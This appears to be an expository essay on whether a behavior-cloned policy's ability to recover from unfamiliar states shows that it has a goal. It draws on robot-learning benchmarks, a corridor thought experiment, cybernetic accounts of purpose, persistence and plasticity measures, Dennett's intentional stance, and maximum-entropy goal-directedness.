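# Recovery from unfamiliar states as a test of whether a cloned policy has a goal

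## What the recovery test asks of a cloned policy

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to imitate an expert. A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The expert, which may be a person or a program, performs a task while a recorder stores its observations and actions. Supervised learning then adjusts the policy until it outputs the expert's action in each recorded situation. The resulting policy is called a clone, and engineers have made clones that steer cars, move robot arms and play video games.

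Cloned policies tend to work well in situations like the recorded ones, but many fail to return to the expert's course once something pushes them off it. According to an old idea in cybernetics and philosophy, a system has a goal if it reaches a target despite disturbances. People who accept that idea may take the failure as proof that the clone copied the expert's movements without acquiring the expert's goal.

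In an early example from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) recorded a person steering a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart and trained a controller to reproduce the joystick position from the game image. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off, and the game then puts it back in the center. The clone kept falling off, and training it on more laps of expert driving didn't help, because the laps resembled one another and showed little about how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., their clone often got stuck against an obstacle. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the clone had no example of jumping from right beside one.

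A clone can copy an expert's actions closely and still drift from the expert's path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, therefore distinguish on-expert error, which is how far the clone's actions differ from the expert's along the expert's demonstrations, from trajectory error, which is how far their paths diverge when each runs from the same start. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, explains the drift for a simulated car. Training reduces error in the states the expert visited, but in use the clone's small errors carry it into states the expert never demonstrated, where its errors can compound.

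An unfamiliar, or off-distribution, state is one that the expert's recorded behavior never or almost never contains. A perturbation is any change, imposed or accidental, that moves a system off its course, such as a shove or the clone's own wrong turn. The target is the outcome that an observer sees the system reach or approach, whether or not the system has that outcome as a goal. A system recovers if, after a perturbation, it returns to a course that reaches the target.

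Current robot models show the same gap between ordinary success and recovery. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replays a fixed series of actions to put a simulated robot into a spoiled intermediate state, then hands control to the policy under test with the original instruction. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the model UnifoLM completed 98.83% of trials from normal starting positions and 48.00% from the spoiled states. Another model, π0.5, completed 94.17% and 64.40%, respectively. The recovery rates depend on how Li and colleagues chose the states. They kept only those from which four reference policies succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts, excluding the easiest and hardest states. The reversal in the two models' ranking is more informative than either rate because it shows that success from normal starts is a poor guide to recovery.

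### The argument from failure to steer back

Let G be the expert's goal in some task, such as getting the kart to the finish. The argument under test is as follows.

1. The expert has G.
2. Whatever has G steers back toward G when something displaces it.
3. The clone does not steer back.
4. So the clone lacks G.

Some robotics researchers draw conclusions close to (4). In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects in LIBERO scenes and found that the performance of models that scored above 90% on the standard layouts nearly collapsed. The arm went to where the object had been in training, and when the researchers removed the object, the gripper closed on air. They attribute the high scores to rote memorization and say the models don't genuinely understand the task. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark, replaced the target object in the instruction with another object from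 the scene. The models carried on with the original task, and the paper likens them to "visual pattern matchers".

These conclusions are about understanding, and applying them to goals takes a further step. They also rest on more than a low score, because an arm that reaches for the old location is positive evidence of a memorized movement. Not every policy trained on demonstrations fails this way. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, trained a small model on demonstrations that they had rearranged so that objects stood almost anywhere within reach. The model still succeeded in 86.5% of episodes when the target was 28 cm from its usual place. Premise (3) is false for that policy and that disturbance, so the argument does not apply there.

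The argument depends mostly on premise (2), which is plausible because people attribute goals largely to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with two players of tic-tac-toe. One searches the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching player then adapts, and the table player loses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly suggests that the hallmark of goal-directed behavior is perhaps the way goals combine with knowledge of the world to guide action flexibly. A displacement is one kind of new circumstance, so a system with G ought to respond to it.

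However, that reasoning supports only a weaker claim than (2), that a system with G does what serves G as far as it can tell and as far as it is able. Premise (2) omits both qualifications. It also sets no limit on the size of the displacement, though no system can recover from every one. Experimenters usually set some limit themselves. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), for example, injects a single disturbance into a robot's run but keeps the relevant object visible, within reach and inside the workspace. The expert cannot be expected to recover from every displacement either. Zhang and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the expert can eventually recover from bounded disturbances, but recordings of smooth performance seldom test that assumption. If the expert could not have recovered, the clone's failure does not distinguish it from the expert.

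The failure in (3) might instead reflect a lack of training on recovery. According to *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), most robot models of this type still learn from successful demonstrations, which show little about what to do after a slip. The paper's training method adds examples of correction, and it raised average success under deliberate disturbance from 20% to 75%. Anyone who explained the original failures by a missing goal now has to say whether the added examples supplied the goal or only a set of useful responses.

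### Recovery as necessary, as sufficient and as evidence

Premise (2) has the form "if G, then recovery", which makes recovery necessary for having G. (4) then follows from (2) and (3). Premise (1) only identifies which goal is at issue. One system that has G but fails to return from a displacement of the permitted size would refute (2) as a general claim.

People also infer that the clone has G because it steers back. That inference requires recovery to be sufficient for G ("if recovery, then G"), which the four steps don't support. Under the recovery criterion, which combines this conditional with its converse, a system has a goal if and only if it reaches the corresponding target despite perturbations. Either conditional could be true without the other.

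Research on both organisms and machines gives reasons for caution about treating recovery as sufficient evidence of a goal. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical work on agency, holds that a system may compensate for disturbances and return to a viable state without any internal organization that anticipates the future. Kieto saw the simulated car leave the lane or even the road, steer back and resume its route, although its training data contained no recovery demonstrations. The data did include starts that were off by up to 0.25 m and 3 degrees, and Kieto suggests that the expert's corrections of these small errors may have generalized to large ones. Kieto did not report how often the car recovered and claims no mechanism for the recoveries. Singh and Kanjilal considered whether a policy might succeed with moved objects by replaying stored movements that happen to fit the test layouts.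 They shuffled the object positions given to the policy but left the camera images correct, and success fell from 0.965 to 0.215. The policy therefore uses the positions it receives, but the experiment does not show whether it computes a way to the object or applies a learned response to each position.

A more modest claim treats recovery as evidence. Write R for recovery under some fixed test. R is evidence for G if it is more probable in systems that have G than in systems that lack it:

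P(R | G) > P(R | not G)

A failure to recover is therefore evidence against G. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of systems with the goal recover, 30% of systems without it do, and an observer starts at even odds. A failure then lowers the probability of G to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or one in eight, and a recovery raises it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or three in four. The observer learns a good deal from the test even though recovery is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the goal. If recovery were necessary, the 90% would be 100%, and a failure would rule G out. If it were sufficient, the 30% would be zero, and a recovery would prove G.

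Some evaluators already grade goals in a roughly similar way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, describes a protocol for estimating how far a system behaves with intent. On its scale, level 0 is purely reactive behavior with no goal representation, and level 3 is a system that maintains its goals despite distractors or moderate perturbations.

### A corridor and four clones

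In a hypothetical experiment, a robot drives down a corridor three lanes wide and 20 cells long, with a charger at the far end of the middle lane. At each step, the robot moves forward one cell and may also switch to a neighboring lane. The expert drives only in the middle lane, so its recordings cover 20 of the 60 cells and contain a single action, "forward".

Four clones learn from these recordings. All of them output "forward" in every middle-lane cell, so they score perfectly on every measure of copying accuracy on the expert's data. They differ in what they do in a side lane.

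- Clone A drives straight on.
- Clone B follows a stored rule, "move to the middle".
- Clone C computes a route to wherever it sees the charger.
- Clone D computes a route as C does, but it misreads a side lane as the middle one.

Suppose that after eight steps somebody pushes each robot into the left lane. A continues down that lane and ends up beside the charger. B moves to the middle lane and reaches the charger. C calculates that the charger is ahead and to the right, changes lanes and reaches it. D registers its position as the middle lane, so it plans a route straight ahead and also ends up beside the charger.

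| | Recovers | Does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Computes a route to the charger** | C | D |
| **Computes no route** | B | A |

If C always changes lanes at the first opportunity, B and C act alike in all 60 cells, and so do A and D. While the charger stays where it is, we can't tell B from C or A from D using any record of positions and actions. Moving the charger to the end of the left lane would make B and C act differently, much as reversing the rules did for the two tic-tac-toe players.

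B resembles the machine in the essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, whose program finds things that look blue and fires a laser at them. An onlooker may credit that robot with the aim of reducing the amount of blue in the world, but according to the essay it doesn't minimize anything and does what its program specifies. The difference between A and B has a real counterpart in the racing kart. Its controller was a weighted sum of the color values in a small image, so it could not compute a route. Ross and colleagues later let the clone drive, collected the expert's steering for the situations it got into, and retrained it on everything gathered so far. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track, though its controller was still a weighted sum and only the weights had changed.

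It is less clear whether cloning can produce C or D. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that it can, because a competent imitator of a planner's decisions should learn an approximate planning process. Nobody can settle the question for a large network by reading its formula, as they can for the kart's controller.

The table shows which policies compute a route, but that doesn't settle which of them have the goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argues that searching for the best action is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness, so even the claim that C has the goal needs some argument. Whether D has it is disputed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities, and on that measure an agent of limited ability can still be highly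 goal-directed. If D's faulty lane reading counts as a limit on its ability, D does as well as it can and so counts as goal-directed. Someone who ties goals to successful prediction may object that "it will do what gets it to the charger" predicts the wrong move for D in every side lane. A defender can answer that the prediction is correct if it starts from the lane that D registers. But an observer who sees only behavior could make the same prediction work for A by attributing the same goal and the same misreading to A.

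To argue that D has the goal, one has to appeal to its internal workings. If D's lane reading is corrected, D drives to the charger from any lane with no further training, whereas A has no such part to correct. If this difference shows that D has the goal, then premise (2) must be given up, because D does not steer back. Anyone who keeps premise (2) must say that D lacks the goal of reaching the charger even while it computes a route there.

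## Purpose as return to a target: the cybernetic account

In the late nineteenth century, the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing blocks it, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path indefinitely. James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, to be the mark of a mind.

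James also described a similar experiment. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. After an experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the frog's movements serve a purpose, because a trigger mechanism would only have moved the stump. James noted that sometimes only the stump does move, and he left open whether their conclusion was sound.

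His contrast requires more than a return after a push. Filings pulled a short way from a bare magnet fly back to it, so they pass a test that only displaces them. They fail when something blocks the direct path. In the corridor example, clone B, which stores the rule "move to the middle", would also drive straight into an obstacle in the middle lane. Clone C could plan a way around it if its route-finding accounted for obstacles.

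### Control by error

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between a current state and an intended one. In an essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, he and Bigelow applied this idea to machines, animals and people. The essay was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

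In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) examine what affects an object and what changes it produces, leaving aside its internal structure. They then classify behavior by dividing it into kinds, dividing one of those kinds further, and so on.

| Left-hand kind | Right-hand kind |
|---|---|
| Active: the object supplies the energy | Passive: a thrown stone |
| Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
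| With feedback: a machine that steers by a lamp's light | Without feedback: a machine aimed at a lamp it cannot sense |
| Predictive: a cat running to where a mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behavior as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. The paper acknowledges that this wording is vague and uses machines to narrow it. A clock moves toward no particular final condition, so its behavior is not purposeful, although its maker had a purpose. A person can fire a gun at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose built into its operation.

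They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback. In such behavior, the difference between the object's present state and the final one, called the error, determines what the object does next. Teleology had a bad name because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. This definition avoids that problem, since the error that steers the object exists in the present.

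A machine that steers toward a lamp works as follows.

1. Light from the lamp reaches a sensor, which registers the lamp's direction.
2. The machine compares that direction with its own heading. The difference is the error.
3. The steering turns the machine so as to reduce the error.
4. The turn changes the direction from which the light arrives, and the machine starts again from step 1 with a new error.

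As a simple model, let e be the error in degrees, k the fraction of it that the steering removes at each step, and d any outside disturbance:

e(next) = (1 − k) × e + d

With k = 0.5 and no disturbance, an error of 20 degrees falls to 10 and then to 5. If a bump adds 30 degrees during the next step, the error jumps to 32.5 and then falls to about 16 and 8. The machine recovers without a record of the bump or a plan for dealing with it. If k is greater than 2, however, the machine overshoots by more each time and the error grows.

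Every clone that acts on what it observes is in a feedback loop, because its actions change what it observes next. The feedback is negative only where the clone's response reduces the error. The racing-kart clone received images of the track the whole time but kept falling off until Ross and colleagues trained it on the expert's corrections.

Rosenblueth and colleagues are inconsistent about whether purpose requires such a loop. They write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet their scheme includes purposeful behavior without feedback. They explain that signals from the goal must direct the behavior at some time, and that behavior without feedback receives none once it is under way. This reconciles the two statements for a snake that sees a frog and then strikes too fast to correct its aim, but not for the machine that cannot sense the lamp, because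 only the person who aimed it ever received a signal from the lamp.

Premise (2) of the argument from failure holds that whatever has a goal steers back toward it. The 1943 essay supports this premise only on the stricter of its two positions, that purpose requires feedback during the behavior. On that position, clone A has no purpose, since it drives straight on in every lane. If purpose requires only a final condition, A may be like the machine aimed at the lamp, and its failure to return shows only that it acts without feedback.

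Later writers disagree about what kind of theory the essay offers. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) classes it as an account of internal mechanism, whereas *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) classes it as behaviorist. Both descriptions have some basis, because the essay sets internal structure aside but still claims that error causes the behavior by controlling it. An observer can test that claim without opening the machine, by moving the lamp or turning the machine and watching whether it corrects its course. A recovery test on a cloned policy is an experiment of this kind.

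### Persistence and plasticity

Three philosophers refined the account over the following decades. Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must modify its behavior with respect to its target. He called this directive correlation. Roughly, a response is directively correlated with its circumstances if different circumstances, within some range, would have led to a correspondingly different response and the same outcome. Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that the distinguishing feature was plasticity, the ability to reach the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence and traced both to the way a system's parts work together.

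*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines plasticity and persistence without using the word "goal". A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for any disturbance within a certain range and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate, so a shove does not test persistence if the robot would have reached the target without compensating. The phrase "within a certain range" supplies the limit that premise (2) lacks, although the range still has to be specified.

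Nagel's example is a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. When the ship moves, the sound arrives from a new angle, and several of the torpedo's parts respond to one another to turn the rudder and bring it back on course. Nagel requires a goal-directed system to have parts that compensate for one another, so he can deny that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed.

Theories of this kind treat goal-directedness as a fact about how a system is organized now. Tugby explains that neither the designer's intentions nor the system's history is essential to it. A weapon could be organized so as to kill people its designer never meant to harm, and a system that came about by accident could still be goal-directed. If these theories are right, the fact that training rewarded copying does not show that a clone lacks a goal. Whether it has one depends on whether the trained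 clone compensates for disturbances.

Braithwaite's version has trouble with systems that rarely or never reach their goals, because it identifies a goal from successful trials. The usual fix is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. Nagel sometimes did this, and Sommerhoff built it into his definition. With this fix, a cloned policy may count as persistent before anyone has disturbed it. But Tugby finds that the simplest definitions of this type also face counterexamples, and he suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains what the system would do.

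Philosophers and biologists still have not settled the matter, and Hill and colleagues cite a recent survey that found no consensus on what "goal-directedness" means in biology. They also object to treating "is goal-directed" and "has a goal" as the same claim, because the first describes an activity and the second suggests something inside the system that might explain it. On their view, birds' nest-building is goal-directed whether it comes from simple rules or from memory and learning, and biologists have to find out which. The recovery criterion ignores this distinction because it infers that a system has a goal directly from a pattern of behavior.

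### Target sets and basins

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* states a similar idea in terms of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how states change over time. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Builders with materials and a blueprint form such a system, because if someone removes a wall at night, they put it back the next day. A satellite does not qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

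The essay's main computational example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². The first step from x = 1 gives 1.004, and x eventually settles near 1.414. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and x falls back toward 1.414.

Flint includes every number the computer can represent in the basin, but the basin for the code in the essay is smaller. If someone overwrites x with −1, the program settles near −1.414. If the new value is 100, the next step overshoots to about −3,899, and the values keep growing in magnitude. The program recovers from moderate changes but not from large ones.

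For many systems, perturbing a run has the same effect as changing its starting point, although the definition lists the two separately. The program's next value of x depends only on the present one, so changing x to 3 halfway through a run has the same effect as starting at 3. A clone that acts only on its current observation is similar, provided that the perturbation leaves the rest of the situation unchanged. For such a clone, persistence and plasticity are the same property. They can differ in a policy with memory, because two runs that reach the same place may have left different records in the policy's memory.

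Flint applies the definition to a whole physical system without singling out a part that does the optimizing. For the racing kart, the system would be the clone, the kart and the track together. Some optimizing systems are not goal-directed agents. One of the essay's examples is a tree, which grows toward full size and sprouts again after someone cuts it down. A ball rolling in a valley also qualifies, but only weakly, because it reaches the same result under few kinds of interference. Adding a robot that carries the ball over barriers makes the system more robust, and Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree.

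The essay also covers what Flint calls retargetability, which is how easily a small change would give a system a different target. Changing a few memory cells in a robot can redirect it to a new location, but no small change redirects the ball. In the corridor, clone C has this property and clone B lacks it.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea put numbers on the two properties. They measure persistence by counting the moves that bring a system closer to its goal and correcting for chance:

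P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number that reduce the distance to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move in that space would do so. Suppose a robot makes 20 moves after a push, 14 of them bring it closer to the goal, and R is 0.5. Then G/N is 0.7, and P = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A system that always moves closer has P = 1, and one that does no better than chance has P = 0.

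R depends on the surroundings. A bacterium at the edge of a dish tends to move toward food at the center whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge leaves it few other directions. In the corridor, every permitted move from the left lane takes the robot forward and closer to the charger, so R = 1 and the formula divides by zero. If we instead measure distance from the middle lane, one of the two permitted moves from the left lane reduces it, so R = 0.5. Clone B then scores 1, as does C if it changes lanes at once, while A and D score −1, so P only separates the clones that recover from those that don't.

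For plasticity, Sommerhoff and Nagel asked whether a system can reach the goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea point out that in one or two dimensions even a random walk gets there eventually if nothing obstructs it. They therefore ask how fast the length of the path grows with the starting distance. They plot median path length against starting distance, fit a straight line, and take

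Q = 1/slope

A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a Q of 1. If each extra centimeter of starting distance adds two centimeters to the path, Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea's first demonstration used recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. These bacteria alternate straight runs with random turns, and their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up the gradient. In most parts of the channel, P was about 0.04. In one typical stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves, or about 52%, went up the gradient, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To measure Q, they drew two arbitrary goal lines across the channel and obtained 0.714 for one and 0.502 for the other.

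In the second demonstration, one person searched with a fingertip for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The subject began each of 40 runs at the center of a grid and moved along its lines until reaching the source. Q was 0.176, and P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 grid units. This range omits larger distances with very few moves.

The subject began to feel the heat at an average of 3.9 units from the source, and persistence was significantly higher within that range. It was still above zero farther out, for example about 0.25 at 10 to 11 units. Lee and McShea attribute this to systematic searching and to the subject's tendency to turn away from the plate's edges, which R did not fully correct for. A positive P therefore doesn't prove that signals from the goal guide a system. A clone could score above chance after a push because of a general habit, such as staying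 away from walls.

By these figures, the person was more persistent than the bacteria and less plastic, but Lee and McShea decline to rank them. They compare goal-directedness to biological fitness, which depends on both the organism and its environment, and both differed here. They note that a person placed in the bacteria's chemical gradient would be concerned with drowning, so a fair comparison would need two tasks that engage each species' abilities to a similar extent.

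The way the experiment measured distance also lowered the person's score. Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in steps along the grid. A source four units across and three up is five units away, yet even a perfect searcher needs seven steps to reach it. If every source lay in that direction, Q could not exceed 0.71.

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is graded, because persistence changed with distance from the heat source and plasticity differed between the two goal lines. This fits everyday cases, though a measure that can take any value between 0 and 1 will usually show gradations. They also conclude that goal-directedness is composite, because the bacteria combined low persistence with high plasticity and the person showed the reverse. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a comparison between species that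 they say is not meaningful.

Their thought experiment supports the second conclusion better. One person always keeps a goal in mind but zigzags toward it, so nearly every move brings a tiny gain and the path is very long. Another mostly makes small, aimless movements but occasionally goes a long way straight toward the goal. The first person has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has low persistence and high plasticity. If one property can be high while the other is low, asking whether a clone "recovers" combines at least two questions: whether it tends to turn back toward the target, and how directly it gets there.

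Q does not measure whether a clone reaches the target at all. Lee and McShea calculated Q for the bacteria using only the tracks that reached the goal line during the recording. A clone that usually crashed but drove straight to the target in its few successful runs could have an excellent Q. Anyone using Q on clones would need to report the success rate as well.

Lee and McShea intend the two measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, not for identifying such systems. They set no value above which a system qualifies, though they allow that research might find one. They suggest using the measures to compare successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. An engineer could similarly compare a clone on the same track before and after retraining, but would have to choose a target before counting any move as progress.

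## Goals as the best prediction of behavior: the intentional stance

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if crediting it with goals and beliefs lets an observer predict its behavior reliably, and better than the alternatives do. His test does not measure progress toward a chosen target.

In *True Believers*, Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, we use a system's material state and the laws of physics, for example to calculate where a dropped clock will land. In the design stance, we assume that the system works as its designer intended. The owner of an alarm clock can predict when it will ring without knowing what is inside, but the prediction fails if the clock is broken. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent.

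1. Assume that the system is rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can perceive.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do what would best serve those wants if the beliefs were true.

People who play chess against a computer usually take the intentional stance. They cannot trace the currents in the chip during a game, but they can predict that the computer will move a threatened queen.

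Correct predictions alone are not enough to justify attributing a goal. Dennett points out that one could credit a lectern with the desire to stay where it is and the belief that it is already there, and the resulting prediction would never fail. The desire adds nothing, though, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, explains that people take the intentional stance because it gives the right predictions and no other stance would work as well. This second condition excludes cases like the lectern.

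*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes this comparison a condition for attributing a goal. The goal must explain a set of cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory signals. "It does what it thinks will get it food" covers all these cases, and probably no single chemical or physiological explanation does. Dennett allows that we can also describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 65 degrees, but one simple mechanism explains everything an ordinary thermostat does, so it seems to fail the condition.

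Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks in what sense goals and beliefs exist if nobody can identify them with particular brain states. He answers that they are patterns, and that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Some groups of cells keep their shape and drift across the grid, and an observer who tracks these "gliders" can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell. The predictions sometimes fail when a glider hits something, but the observer may accept a few errors in return for a much shorter description.

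### Recovery as one prediction among many

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every physical movement on Earth but have no concept of belief or desire. An Earthling hears a woman tell her husband on the phone to bring home a bottle of wine, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. This prediction would amaze the Martians, because the husband could have taken many routes and bought the wine in many shops. Dennett says, in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that such patterns persist by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random", though they are not certain to.

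The intentional stance therefore often predicts recovery. If a road is closed, the husband will probably find another. But the prediction depends on his beliefs as well as his goal. If he has not heard about the closure, he will drive up to the barrier. Romeo, whom William James contrasted with iron filings, fails to achieve his goal because of a false belief. At the end of Shakespeare's play he has reached Juliet, yet he poisons himself because he believes she is dead. An observer who attributed to him only the goal of being with Juliet would predict the wrong action, because that goal explains what he does only in combination with his false belief.

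The cybernetic test is only whether a system reduces its error, so beliefs have no separate role in it. Under the intentional stance, a return to course is one of many things we may predict from a goal, along with what the system will look for, which offers it will refuse and which mistakes it will make. The stance therefore supports only the weaker version of premise (2), that a system does what it believes will serve its goal, as far as it is able.

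Dennett's account also doesn't require the system to plan. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) notes that an agent may be unaware of the reasons for its own behavior, for example when it learned the behavior instead of planning it. Clone B, which has a stored rule for returning to the middle lane, could therefore count as having a goal if that goal predicted its behavior well enough.

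### Playing to win and losing

Adam Shimi's essay *Focus* argues against people who accept Dennett's account and think that attributing a goal to a system means predicting that it will succeed. It makes sense to say that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays to win. It beats most opponents, but it would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program. Shimi thinks it would be wrong to conclude from these losses that AlphaGo no longer has the goal of winning, just as a weak human player may be trying as hard to win as a strong one.

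He therefore separates competence (how well a system achieves a goal) from focus (how hard it is trying to achieve it). He proposes calculating focus with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding outcomes instead of showing it an expert's actions.

1. Write the goal as a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning produces with this reward, including the mediocre ones from partway through training.
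3. Measure the distance from the system's policy to the nearest policy in the collection, for instance by counting the states in which their actions differ.
4. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

Because the collection includes mediocre policies, a system can have high focus and still lose. But the definition needs a minimum amount of training. Reinforcement learning that stops before it changes anything returns its starting policy, so without a minimum, every policy would be in the collection and have maximal focus. Shimi suggested training until the algorithm had updated its estimate for every state at least once. A commenter objected that a Go program that had visited every position would already be extremely capable, so focus would again depend on competence. Shimi later wrote that the condition no longer convinced him and that he had no replacement. He also noted that every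 policy has maximal focus on the trivial goal of being in any state at all, and proposed giving such goals less weight.

The distance measure is also a problem. Changing lanes in the corridor takes no extra time, so reinforcement learning could produce a policy that stays in a side lane until the second-to-last step and still reaches the charger. Clone A, which always drives straight on, differs from that policy in only two of the 60 cells, one in each side lane, so it would have a high focus on the charger despite never recovering. Another commenter gave a similar example in which two agents in a long chain of states head for neighboring states, so their policies are almost identical even though their goals differ.

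These difficulties don't affect Shimi's example, because it doesn't depend on the formula. If we assume AlphaGo is trying to win, we can predict that it will defend its stones and take the territory it can, and those predictions hold even in a game it loses.

### A false belief about the lane

Clone D, which computes a route but misreads a side lane as the middle one, acts like clone A in all 60 cells. Attributing a desire to reach the charger and a false belief about the lane therefore predicts both clones' actions equally well. As long as the charger stays where it is, the simpler rule "drive forward" predicts them just as well without reference to a goal or a belief.

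If the observer moves the charger to the end of the left lane, A still drives forward everywhere. D steers left, because it sees where the charger is but always registers its own position as the middle lane. It keeps steering left after reaching the left lane, and into the wall, because it still registers the charger as one lane to its left. The attributed goal and false belief predict this mistake, but "drive forward" does not. A failure can therefore be evidence that a system has a goal, if the goal and a particular false belief would produce that failure.

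One such test isn't decisive. D's actions so far also fit the rule "steer left, straight or right according to which lane the charger is in", which is about as short as a description that gives D a goal. Suppose the charger is back in the middle lane and the observer puts a box in front of D. If D's route-finding takes account of obstacles, D will swerve, register that it is still behind the box, and swerve again. A rule without a goal now needs a clause about boxes, and would need more for closed lanes or a second charger. The goal and the false belief stay the same, and each new arrangement in which they correctly predict D's behavior strengthens the case for attributing them to D.

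An observer could still attribute a goal to A by saying that it has false beliefs about the lane, the charger's position and the box. But with those beliefs added, the prediction is always "forward", which the simple rule already gave. The intentional stance permits false beliefs only if they improve at least some predictions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) develop a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. They represent a candidate goal as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and measure how much better that function predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

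To get predictions from a utility function, one has to decide how competent the agent is. MacDermott and colleagues cover every level. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent beyond its level of success. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, these model policies have the form

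p(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

Here s is the situation, d is an action, U(d, s) is the utility expected from it, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β expresses competence. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The goal-directedness of a policy π with respect to U is then

MEG = max E[Σ (ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n))]

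where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all the decisions in a run, E is the average over what π does, and the maximum is over the model policies.

In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

1. The best model policy also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which corresponds to β = ln 2.
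2. Its average log probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. A uniform predictor gives each direction a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, because halving β gives the same model policy. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the model with a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse could get a negative score, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

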